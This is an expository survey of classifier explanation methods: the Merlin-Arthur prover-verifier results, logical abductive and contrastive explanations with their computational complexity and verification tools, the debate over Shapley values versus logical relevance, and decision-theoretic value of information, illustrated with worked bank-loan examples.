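The lead over the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic probably comes from CLIP rather than the game. Before the game, Arthur was trained on all 10,000 scores and reached 86.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, 81.4 per cent on COCOLogic and 77.1 per cent on ImageNet. With Merlin's 32 scores, his accuracy fell by 2.6, 6.0 and 10.0 percentage points respectively. These drops are a better measure of how much the explanation reduces accuracy than the comparison with the ordinary network.

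Most of the loss seems to come from the limit on the number of concepts. On ImageNet, completeness on validation images rose from 56.0 per cent with four concepts to 69.0 per cent with 64. When Turan and colleagues gave Morgana no weight in Arthur's training, soundness was only 10.4 per cent on ImageNet and 37.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. A small weight brought soundness close to 100 per cent and hardly changed completeness.

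Training can still fail. With eight concepts on CIFAR-100, average completeness on validation images was 71 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points over ten runs. That spread is consistent with nine good runs and one that failed almost completely on new images.

### Is soundness really that high?

The soundness figures are hard to reconcile with the completeness figures. On ImageNet, Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selection for 33 per cent of images, either naming a wrong class or answering "Don't know". When he names a wrong class, Morgana could have fooled him by copying Merlin's selection, yet she fooled him in only 0.06 per cent of cases.

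Either Arthur answers "Don't know" for almost all of those images, or the trained Morgana is far weaker than a simple copy of Merlin. The published results don't separate wrong answers from "Don't know". Arthur's training on Merlin's selections never rewards "Don't know", so a weak Morgana is a serious possibility. Turan and colleagues claim robustness only against the adversary they trained. Their code is public, so anyone who trains the classifier can count the wrong answers, which gives an upper bound on soundness without any new adversary.

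Even if the soundness figures are right, the theorem guarantees nothing for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. With 100 classes, the completeness and soundness errors must total less than about 1 per cent for the theorem to guarantee anything, and the completeness error alone is 17 per cent on CIFAR-100. The theorem is more useful for CLEVR-Hans3, which has only three classes and on which Morgana never succeeded. If the classes are equally common and Arthur does equally well on each, the guarantee is about 0.83 of a possible 0.92 bits per class. With a soundness error of zero, the asymmetric feature correlation drops out of the formula, apart from sampling error. But the guarantee still requires a Morgana who would have found at least some misleading features if there were any.

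### Shortcuts in the training data

The CLEVR-Hans datasets also have versions with deliberate shortcuts. In the training images of one class, for instance, a certain cube is always grey, although colour isn't part of the class rule. The test images don't have this pattern, so a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes. Turan and colleagues added different amounts of training data without shortcuts and measured accuracy on the test images.

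| Training data without shortcuts | CLEVR-Hans3, non-linear concept model | CLEVR-Hans3, Neural Concept Verifier | CLEVR-Hans7, non-linear concept model | CLEVR-Hans7, Neural Concept Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

The paper reports that the Neural Concept Verifier had the highest test accuracy in every setting, but the first row contradicts this for CLEVR-Hans3. The game could explain this pattern. Morgana can't use a grey cube that occurs only in one class, just as she couldn't use the water in the ship example. With 1 per cent of clean data, about 105 images, she may find grey cubes in other classes, and Arthur learns not to rely on them. Turan and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but the rise from 94.2 to 97.1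 per cent fits it well.

### Trusting the concept extractor

Using concepts makes the game practical for photographs, but the user now has to trust the concept extractor, so one trained network is being used to explain another. The players see only the extractor's scores, so Morgana can't expose a concept whose name is misleading. Suppose CLIP gives photographs a high score for "boat" because they contain water. Merlin shows the score for "boat", Arthur names the class, and the user concludes that the classifier recognises boats. The score counts as a legitimate feature in the game because it does predict the class.

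Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier inherits CLIP's biases, and they cite work showing that such concepts can differ from what experts mean by them. The risk is smaller for the coloured shapes, because readers can check whether an entry for a grey cube corresponds to a grey cube. A score for "rodeo" depends on the whole photograph in a way that is hard to check.

### Retrieval with language models

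*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the protocol to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search system. The model plays Arthur. During training, Merlin supplies helpful evidence and Morgana inserts misleading text, and Arthur doesn't know where the text came from. This is meant to teach the model to treat documents as evidence that has to support the answer. Parcalabescu explains the practical motive in an online summary, also called *Bounding Hallucinations*. If a system answers nine out of ten questions correctly but nothing marks the wrong answer, someone has to check all ten.

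Soundness means something different when Morgana can insert text instead of only selecting it. She can add a false sentence to a document, whereas she couldn't add a hull to a photograph of an island. If the sentence is plausible and directly answers the question, Arthur can reject it only by using outside knowledge or finding a contradiction elsewhere in the document. High soundness against such a Morgana would be valuable, but it would partly measure what the model already knows. Merlin and Morgana also rely on an explainable AI method, so their strength depends on its quality.

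### Gaps in the evidence

Only the digit experiment compares the bound with a measured precision. The coloured shapes would allow a second comparison, because their concept values are discrete and the same combinations can recur in many images. Turan and colleagues mention this possibility but don't estimate the precision. CLIP's scores are continuous, so precision can't be estimated by counting images that share the same values.

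The image experiments also come from a small group of researchers. *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Zuse Institute Berlin's page for a research project that ran from 2023 to 2026, lists both the original classifier and the Neural Concept Verifier among the project's results. The pixel results in the later paper are therefore not an independent replication. The work on retrieval has different lead authors, but one of its authors, Kristian Kersting, also worked on the Neural Concept Verifier.

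The evidence that concepts help human readers consists of examples from six ImageNet classes, for which Turan and colleagues list the concepts that Merlin chose most often. The list for "cowboy hat" contains fedora, cowgirl, rodeo, southwestern and boots, while the list for "candle" includes yen and cover. Turan and colleagues chose these classes as illustrations and say that the quality varies across the other classes. A linear concept model produced similar lists. A more informative test would show people Merlin's selections for a classifier with a known shortcut and record how many notice the shortcut.

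## Can relevance be read from the classifier's function without any data?

Unlike the Merlin-Arthur protocol, logical definitions of relevance need neither representative test data nor a capable Morgana. Under these definitions, a set of entries explains a decision if holding those entries fixed keeps the class the same whatever values the other entries take, even if the resulting input is unrealistic. Checking this requires only the classifier's function and the permitted values of each entry.

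Suppose a bank records whether each applicant owns a house ($x_1$), has a steady job ($x_2$) and has a bank account ($x_3$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It accepts anyone who owns a house, and also anyone who has both a steady job and a bank account. In symbols, it accepts if $x_1=1$, or if $x_2=1$ and $x_3=1$.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let $f$ be the classifier and $y$ the case being explained. A set $S$ of entries is sufficient if

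$$f(x)=f(y)\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ with } x_S=y_S .$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any of its entries. Another abductive explanation of the same decision may still have fewer entries. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls such a set a sufficient reason. A contrastive explanation is a set of entries whose values we could change to change the class, where changing only some of them would not be enough.

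| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | accept | {1} and {2,3} | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| (1,0,1) | accept | {1} | {1} |
| (0,1,0) | refuse | {1,3} | {1} and {3} |

The first applicant would be accepted for the house alone, or for the job and the account together. They would be refused only if they lost the house and either the job or the account. The third applicant was refused for having neither a house nor an account, and getting either one would be enough to be accepted.

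The last two columns determine each other. Every abductive explanation shares an entry with every contrastive one. If two shared none, someone could switch the class without changing any entry in the abductive explanation, which is supposed to fix the class. Conversely, a set that overlaps with every contrastive explanation is sufficient, because no change outside it can switch the class. The abductive explanations are therefore the minimal sets that overlap with all the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this hitting-set duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty devices.

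An entry is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. By the duality, it then also occurs in a contrastive one. An entry is necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation. For the applicant (1,1,1), all three entries are relevant and none is necessary. For (1,0,1), only the house is relevant, although the bank's rule also uses the other two entries.

Darwiche and Hirth give an example in which changing one feature at a time would miss a relevant feature. A college admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and meet at least one other condition: an earlier application, high grades, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown, but hasn't applied before and has no work experience. Changing only her hometown wouldn't affect her admission. Yet the exam and the hometown form an abductive explanation,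 so the hometown is relevant. Without high grades, she would have been admitted because of her hometown, which an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know.

A sufficient set has precision 1, measured on the classifier's output, under every data distribution in which it occurs, so the guarantee still holds if a different bank or hospital uses the classifier. Abductive explanations also avoid the mistake that a trained generator makes with ships on water. If the classifier's function ignores the ship's pixels, those pixels never occur in an abductive explanation, however often ships and water appear together.

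### The deletion algorithm

To find one abductive explanation, we can start with all the entries and try to drop them one at a time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, write this out for neural networks. At each step, a program checks whether the remaining entries are still sufficient. If they are, the entry goes, and otherwise it stays. For the applicant (1,1,1), two orders give different answers:

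| Step | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | {2,3} is sufficient, so drop 1 | {1,2} is sufficient, so drop 3 |
| Second | {3} isn't sufficient, so keep 2 | {1} is sufficient, so drop 2 |
| Third | {2} isn't sufficient, so keep 3 | The empty set isn't sufficient, so keep 1 |
| Result | {2,3} | {1} |

One pass is enough because adding entries to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. So if we couldn't drop an entry from a larger set, we still can't drop it after removing others.

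Both answers are correct, but a user who saw only {2,3} might conclude that the house didn't matter. The order also affects the size of the explanation and the time needed to find it. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which entries are important, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that.

Listing all the explanations would show which entries are relevant, but there can be a great many. Suppose a classifier accepts an input if at least 11 of its 21 yes-or-no entries are 1, and in this input all 21 are 1. Any 11 entries form an abductive explanation, so every entry is relevant and none is necessary. There are 352,716 such explanations.

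### How hard is it to decide?

The difficulty depends on the type of classifier and the question. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, collect and extend the known results. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows only as a fixed power of the classifier's size.

| Classifier | Is a given set sufficient? | Is a given entry relevant? |
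|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Easy | Easy |
| Monotonic classifier | Easy | NP-hard |
| Free binary decision diagram | Easy | NP-hard |
| Random forest or neural network | Hard in general | In $\Sigma_2^P$ |
| Formula in disjunctive normal form | Hard in general | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |

In a decision tree, every input follows one branch to a class. To explain the class of a given input, we can take each branch that ends in a different class and list the features of the input that violate the branch's conditions. The minimal lists are the contrastive explanations, and the features in them are the relevant ones. There are at most as many lists as branches, so finding them is quick.

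A classifier is monotonic if raising an entry never lowers the class, as in the bank's rule. To check whether a set of entries is sufficient for an acceptance, we give all the others their lowest values and run the classifier once. This makes the deletion algorithm fast. Deciding whether a particular entry is relevant is much harder, because it requires finding a sufficient set in which that entry is indispensable, and there may be exponentially many sets. Deciding whether an entry is necessary takes only one check, because it is necessary exactly when all the others together aren't sufficient.

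The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works for every response?". Relevance has this form when checking sufficiency is hard, with a set of entries as the choice and all the ways of filling in the rest as the responses. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe it is strictly larger.

These results concern the worst case. In his survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects to treating such problems as hopeless in practice. Programs that solve logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables, and he reports that logical explanations of random forests were faster to compute than heuristic ones. He also argues that even decision trees need this kind of analysis. For example, a tree for the bank's rule might test the job first and the house second. The branch for the applicant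 (1,0,1) then contains both entries, although the house alone is sufficient.

Finding the explanation with the fewest entries is harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied a relaxed version for functions of $d$ yes-or-no entries. They call a set of entries $\delta$-relevant if fixing it preserves the classifier's decision with probability at least $\delta$ when the other entries are set by fair coin tosses. With $\delta=1$, this is sufficiency. For $0.5 \le \delta < 1$, deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set with at most $k$ entries exists is complete for the complexity class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, which they describe as beyond the scope of conventional computing.

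The problem is hard because there are many possible sets to choose from and because we have to count exactly how many fillings preserve the class. Sampling removes most of the second difficulty if we accept sets whose probability is very close to $\delta$, but choosing among the sets remains hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set that is at most $d^{1-\alpha}$ times as large as the smallest one, for any fixed $\alpha>0$. With $d=784$ and $\alpha=0.1$ this factor is about 400, although the theorem describes growth with $d$ and doesn't give a bound for any particular $d$. Showing the whole input is always within a factor of $d$ of the smallest set, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can hardly do better than showing everything.

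*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) establishes the same kind of hardness result for single decision trees, so the hardness doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that it can even be hard to find a relaxed set with no unnecessary entries. If the set must be sufficient without exception, the deletion algorithm is still fast for trees, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be close to the shortest.

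### Explaining neural networks with verification tools

For a neural network, each step of the deletion algorithm is a verification query, in which a program either proves that no permitted change to the free entries alters the class or finds a change that does. An image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels needs 784 queries, which would take more than two hours at ten seconds each. According to Bassan and colleagues, each query is an NP-complete problem, so the time can also rise steeply with the size of the network.

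Recent work reduces the computation needed by approximating the network in a way that can't produce a false guarantee. The simplest approximation calculates a range for every neuron. In a toy example from Bassan and colleagues, the input is (0,1,1) and the outputs for the two classes are 15 and 46. With the last two entries fixed and the first varying between 0 and 1, the first output stays between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. The second class always has the higher output, so the two fixed entries are sufficient. If the ranges had overlapped, the result would have been inconclusive, because calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones.

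Bassan and colleagues use the same principle to shrink the network. They merge neurons that behave alike and keep track of the error, so the smaller network outputs ranges that contain the original outputs. Any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the first explanations are larger than necessary. The algorithm then restores some of the neurons and tries to drop more entries from the explanation, repeating this until the explanation is minimal for the original network too. They report smaller explanations and shorter run times than earlier verification-based methods, and found that the sets chosen by heuristic methods were usually not sufficient.

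Boumazouza and colleagues free many entries at once, and checking each entry separately isn't enough to make this safe. For the applicant (1,1,1), the bank could ignore any one of the three entries, but ignoring the first two together could change the decision. Their method therefore bounds the joint effect by enclosing the network's outputs between linear functions, which give a limit on how much each entry can reduce the winning class's lead. If the lead is 5 and four entries could reduce it by at most 1, 1, 2 and 4, the first three can vary freely together, since they could reduce it by at most 4 in total.

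With two classes, the largest group of entries that can be left free to vary consists of those with the smallest effects. Finding the largest group is harder with ten classes, because the predicted class must stay ahead of each of the nine others, which makes the task a version of the knapsack problem. The linear bounds are conservative, so the explanation may still contain unnecessary entries, which an exact method can remove if it is fast enough for the network.

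Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10, where they say exact methods become intractable. This is progress, but CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that verification queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". The paper studies a simpler design, in which a separate small network processes each entry and the classifier adds up the results. For this design, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of entries.

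Explanations remain slow to compute for other designs. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) studies networks whose neurons send on-or-off signals over time. Computing explanations for these networks with a standard logic solver took on the order of hours, so the paper also tests another type of solver.

### What if most possible inputs are unrealistic?

Abductive explanations would have a problem even with unlimited computing power, because a single unrealistic input that changes the class makes a set of features insufficient. Such inputs are easy to find for a neural network that classifies images.

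The hitting-set duality shows how this affects the size of the explanations. Suppose that, for a certain digit, every group of 20 of the 784 pixels can be set to values that change the class, but no group of 19 can. A sufficient set can then leave at most 19 pixels free, so every abductive explanation contains 765 pixels. Every group of 20 is a contrastive explanation, so every pixel is relevant. This result is correct under the definition, but the user learns almost nothing from it about which part of the digit matters.

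Real networks are less uniform, but the tendency toward large explanations is well known. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* describes exact sufficient reasons as usually too big in practice. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva write in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) that explanations are often far larger than people can take in.

A large explanation could still accurately describe a fragile classifier. If 20 odd pixels really can make the classifier read a 7 as a 2, someone protecting it from attack should know this. But a doctor who wants to know why a scan was labelled "tumour" has no reason to care about images that no scanner could produce. Researchers have tried three ways to exclude such inputs or give them less weight.

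**Domain constraints.** Marques-Silva's survey covers work that considers only possible inputs. In the bank example, suppose employers pay only into bank accounts, so nobody has a steady job without an account. For the applicant (1,1,1), the job alone is now sufficient, and the abductive explanations are {1} and {2}. The account is now irrelevant because the job implies it.

Considering only inputs that can occur makes the explanation shorter and requires rules for which inputs are possible, but no probabilities. For tabular data, an expert can often write these rules, for example that nobody has worked for more years than they have lived. For images, nobody has a usable rule for which arrays of pixels are photographs. A trained network could classify them, but the guarantee would then depend on a second network.

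Like the conditional data distribution, constraints can also make a feature count as relevant when the classifier ignores it. If a classifier outputs the first entry of its input and ignores an exact copy of that entry, excluding inputs in which the two differ makes the copy alone sufficient, and therefore relevant. If every realistic picture of a ship includes water, the ship becomes a sufficient reason for a classifier that responds only to water. In the extreme case where only the data points in the dataset count as realistic, any feature that occurs in just one of them is sufficient, even a patch of sky. Constraints therefore help most when they exclude impossible inputs, rather than inputs that just haven't been observed.

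Bassan et al. and Boumazouza et al. let the free entries vary only within a small distance $\epsilon$ of their actual values. All the inputs considered then look almost the same as the case, so the objection that they are unrealistic is much weaker. The restriction also lets researchers use existing tools for testing robustness.

But the answer now depends on $\epsilon$. Suppose a classifier accepts if $4a+b+c$ is greater than 3, and the case has $a=b=c=1$, so the score is 6. If the entries can take any value from 0 to 1, the only abductive explanation is $a$. If each entry can fall by at most 0.4, the score can't drop below 3.6, so no entry needs to be held fixed and the explanation is empty, even though the classifier relies on $a$ as much as before. With a small $\epsilon$, the explanation shows which entries must be held fixed to preserve the decision under slight disturbances. It can't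 show whether a classifier relies on the water around a ship, because replacing the water with a dry dock takes larger changes than a small $\epsilon$ allows.

The third option is a probabilistic explanation, which accepts a set of features that fixes the class for most settings of the remaining features. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) presents these $\delta$-relevant sets as a way to make explanations easier to interpret, though their guarantee has exceptions. For binarised neural networks, whose weights and signals take only two values, Izza and colleagues report explanations that are one-third to two-thirds shorter than abductive ones.

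The deletion algorithm becomes less reliable, because adding an entry can now lower the probability. If every filling is equally likely, the bank accepts 62.5 per cent of all inputs but only 50 per cent of those without a steady job. Suppose we want to explain the acceptance of (1,0,1) and require a probability of at least 0.6. The algorithm tries the entries in the order 1, 2, 3. It can't drop the house, since {2,3} has a probability of 0.5, and it ends with {1}, even though the empty set already meets the requirement with a probability of 0.625.

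Such failures may be uncommon. Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8 per cent of the approximate explanations had no smaller acceptable subset. The order of deletion still affects the result, as it does with exact explanations. In their example with a threshold of 0.7, one order gives an explanation with two entries when one would be enough.

The more serious problem is that Izza and colleagues count all points in the input space equally, which amounts to assuming a uniform distribution. For images, almost all of these points are noise, so a probability of 0.95 describes how the classifier responds to a few real pixels surrounded by random ones. This is the same situation in which a cat-shaped selection from a black image produces a cat. Using a realistic distribution solves this, but the probability is then the precision of the feature, and computing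 it requires the conditional data distribution that the logical approach was meant to avoid.

### Do Shapley values contradict logical relevance?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued in several papers that Shapley values are an unsuitable measure of importance because they conflict with logical relevance. They compute exact Shapley values for small functions, with all inputs equally likely. The entries are then independent, so the conditional and interventional value functions agree and the conflict can't be due to correlated data.

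One can read the classifier in Marques-Silva and Huang as a warning light controlled by an input with four entries. Entry 1 is 1 if the light has been switched off, and entries 2 to 4 are 1 if the corresponding sensor fires. The light comes on if exactly one sensor fires and the light has not been switched off. For (0,0,0,0), the light has not been switched off but no sensor fires, so the output is 0.

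| Entry | Logical status | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the switch) | Irrelevant | 0.172 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (the sensors) | Relevant | −0.120 each |

The only abductive explanation is {2,3,4}. If none of the three sensors is triggered, the light stays off whatever the switch's position. Yet the switch has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

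The switch's score is large because learning that it isn't off doubles the probability that the light comes on, from 3 in 16 across all possible inputs to 3 in 8. The score is positive because this is evidence for the light coming on, though the silent sensors then outweigh it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject an explanation based on the sign of the score, because the switch plays no part in producing or changing the output. This is true in the logical sense of playing a part, but the dispute is about whether a score should follow that sense.

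*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the two approaches might measure different things. It argues that one can construct classifiers in which an entry that is very important for the prediction gets a score of zero, and that such a score would mislead people however it was interpreted. It also quotes a promise from the early literature on Shapley values that entries with an identical influence on the prediction get equal contributions. The related promise that an entry with no influence gets zero doesn't cover the switch, despite its wording, because the mathematical condition is that the function ignores the entry for every input, and this function doesn't ignore the switch.

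A score of zero for a relevant entry is harder to defend. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a classifier that outputs entry 2 if entry 1 is 1, and entry 3 if entry 1 is 0. In the case (1,1,1), the abductive explanations are {1,2} and {2,3}, so entry 1 is relevant. Its Shapley value, the average change in expected output from learning entry 1, is zero because two effects cancel out. If we already know only entry 2, learning entry 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If we already know only entry 3, learning entry 1 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5. In all other situations it makes no difference. A user who reads the zero as "this entry doesn't matter" is therefore mistaken.

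To find out how common such conflicts are, Marques-Silva and Huang went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no entries. They report the share of functions for which a conflict occurs on at least one of the 16 inputs. Their counts also give the share of all function-input pairs, which is much lower:

| Conflict | Share of functions | Share of function-input pairs |
|---|---|---|
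| An irrelevant entry has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant entry ranks above a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant entry has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant entry has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column is closer to what a user would see when asking about one decision. Both columns are weak evidence about trained classifiers, since most of the listed functions are arbitrary patterns that no one would learn from data. The first row is unsurprising, because an entry can be irrelevant to one decision and still affect the average output.

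Huang and Marques-Silva suggest replacing Shapley values with a ranking of entries by how often they occur in abductive explanations, giving more weight to shorter explanations. Irrelevant entries then always score zero. Without the weighting, the three entries of the applicant (1,1,1) would score equally, because each occurs in one of the two explanations, even though the house is sufficient alone and the other two entries aren't. The Shapley values, computed with all inputs equally likely, are 0.21 for the house and 0.08 for each of the others, which is a more sensible ranking here than equal scores.

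Counting explanations can take exponentially long. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that redefining the Shapley value wouldn't avoid such long computations. For a class of logical circuits that includes free binary decision diagrams, a program can compute ordinary Shapley values efficiently, but deciding whether an entry is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant entries would show which entries are relevant, so no efficient algorithm can compute it for these circuits unless P = NP.

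## What is a feature worth to someone who must act on it?

A loan officer or a doctor wants to know which features would help them decide well. In decision theory, a feature's value is how much knowing it improves the expected result of the best possible decision. This definition involves only the person's options, the facts they are unsure about and what is at stake, so it doesn't require a classifier.

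### The value of information

A decision problem consists of possible states of the world, possible actions, and a payoff $u(a,s)$ for each action $a$ and state $s$. The decision-maker doesn't know the state, only how probable each one is. Without further information, the best expected payoff is

$$R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb E\,[u(a,s)].$$

Someone who sees a signal $v$ before acting can choose a different action for each value of the signal, so the best expected payoff becomes

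$$R_V=\mathbb E_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb E\,[u(a,s)\mid v]\Bigr].$$

The value of information is the difference $R_V-R_\varnothing$. A signal can be any observation, such as a column of a table or the presence of a feature in an image.

Suppose a lender earns 1 if an applicant repays, loses 2 if the applicant defaults, and earns nothing by refusing. If 30 per cent of applicants would default, lending to everyone earns an average of $0.7-0.6=0.10$ per applicant, which is better than refusing everyone. A loan with default risk $p$ earns $1-3p$ on average, so the lender should refuse applicants whose risk is above one third.

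Suppose 40 per cent of applicants have a record of late payments. Their default risk is 0.6, against 0.1 for the others. A lender who can see the record refuses the late payers and earns 0.7 on each of the remaining 60 per cent, or 0.42 per applicant. The record is worth 0.32, the increase over what the lender would earn without it. An income band that only moves the risk to 0.32 or 0.28 is worth nothing, because the lender makes the loan in both cases.

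| Signal | Default risk | Mutual information with default | Best payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.6 for 40%, 0.1 for 60% | 0.21 bits | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Income band | 0.32 for half, 0.28 for half | 0.001 bits | 0.10 | 0 |
| Perfect record | 0 for 8%, 0.326 for 92% | 0.043 bits | 0.10 | 0 |
| Region | 0.4 for half, 0.2 for half | 0.035 bits | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A perfect record carries more information about default than the region does, but it is worthless to this lender because it never leads to a refusal.

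A feature's value is never negative, since a decision-maker can ignore the feature, but it depends on the payoffs. If each default cost 2.33 instead of 2, the lender would break even at a default risk of 0.30, and the income band would be worth about 0.03.

A feature's worth also depends on what the decision-maker already knows. A second copy of the late-payment record adds nothing to the first. But when the class depends on whether exactly one of two coins shows heads, the second coin is valuable only to someone who has seen the first. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls signals substitutes when they reveal less the more one already knows.

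### An entropy for every decision

According to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), the formal study of the value of information goes back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) defined the information in an experiment as the expected drop in uncertainty. He suggested deriving the measure of uncertainty from the losses in the decision at hand.

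Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call this measure the generalised entropy. For a distribution $P$ over states and a loss $L$, it is the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve:

$$H(P)=\inf_a \mathbb E_{s\sim P}\,[L(s,a)].$$

For the lender, we can take the loss to be the shortfall compared with someone who knows the state. Lending to a defaulter then costs 2 and refusing a good customer costs 1, so the entropy at risk $p$ is the smaller of $2p$ and $1-p$. The entropy is 0.6 before the lender sees anything. With the late-payment record, it is 0.4 for the risky group and 0.2 for the others, or 0.28 on average. The drop is 0.32, which is again the value of information.

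Below a risk of one third, the graph of this entropy is a straight line, so the average entropy after seeing the income band equals the entropy before. Shannon's entropy, which is used for mutual information, is curved everywhere, so every signal that changes the probabilities reduces it on average.

Shannon's entropy is the smallest expected loss for a forecaster who announces a probability $q(y)$ for each outcome and loses $-\log_2 q(y)$ when $y$ occurs. The forecaster achieves this minimum by announcing the true probabilities. A signal $X$ reduces it from $H(Y)$ to $H(Y\mid X)$, so the signal's value to the forecaster is the mutual information. Grünwald and Dawid give data compression and a type of repeated gambling as problems where this loss is clearly appropriate.

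| Decision | Entropy at risk $p$ | Value of late payments | Value of income band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend or refuse | smaller of $2p$ and $1-p$ | 0.32 | 0 |
| Guess the outcome, losing 1 if wrong | smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ | 0.08 | 0 |
| Forecast with squared error (Brier score) | $2p(1-p)$ | 0.12 | 0.0008 |
| Forecast with logarithmic loss | $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ | 0.21 | 0.0014 |

The rows have different units, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

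Conversely, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that every measure of uncertainty that is concave (its graph never bends upwards) and zero at certainty is the entropy of some decision problem. DeGroot concludes in *Changes in Utility as Information* that choosing a measure of information amounts to choosing a payoff. Mutual information is therefore no more neutral than the lender's measure, and it is a poor guide for someone whose payoff is far from logarithmic.

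### What a single observation is worth

The value of information is an average over all values of the signal, whereas an explanation usually concerns one case. The obvious measure for one case, the change in the best expected payoff, can be negative even when the information is useful. For an applicant with late payments, this payoff falls from 0.10 to 0, so the measure gives −0.10, even though the information lets the lender avoid a bad loan.

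DeGroot instead compares the best action after the observation with the action the person would have taken without it, using the new probabilities for both. Lending to this applicant would have earned −0.8 on average and refusing earns 0, so the observation is worth 0.8. Finding no late payments is worth nothing, because the lender would have made the loan anyway. The average value over all applicants is $0.4\times0.8=0.32$, as before.

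With a logarithmic payoff, DeGroot's measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old. It is never negative, so it avoids the odd negative values that the measure used by Wäldchen and colleagues can give. In data split 90 to 10 between two classes, a feature that makes the classes equally likely has −0.53 bits of information by their measure and 0.74 bits by DeGroot's.

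### Decision-makers with limited abilities

So far, the decision-maker has known every probability and had unlimited time to calculate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit them to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, each of which turns a signal into a probability for each outcome. They define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\,[-\log f[x](y)],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

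where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no signal. The family must allow the decision-maker to ignore the signal, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. If it contains only linear rules with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information is the variance that a linear regression explains.

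Computation can increase usable information, but not mutual information. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. A logistic regression that receives two coin flips as separate inputs can't predict whether exactly one is heads, so the usable information is 0 bits. Adding a third input that records whether the flips differ raises it to 1 bit, although anyone could calculate that input from the other two. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this as making existing information more usable without creating any.

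A zero can therefore mean either that a feature is irrelevant or that the predictors are too weak to use it. The measure can also be negative for a single case, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets as a sign that the model would have done better by ignoring the input.

To estimate usable information, one fits predictors to data and compares their losses, without modelling the inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the error on $N$ cases is at most

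$$4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how flexible the family is and $B$ limits the size of the logarithms. This guarantee is weak for realistic samples. If no predictor ever gives an outcome a probability below 0.01, the second term alone is 0.36 bits for 10,000 cases at 95 per cent confidence, more than the 0.21 bits in the late-payment record. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

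### Dividing the value among the entries

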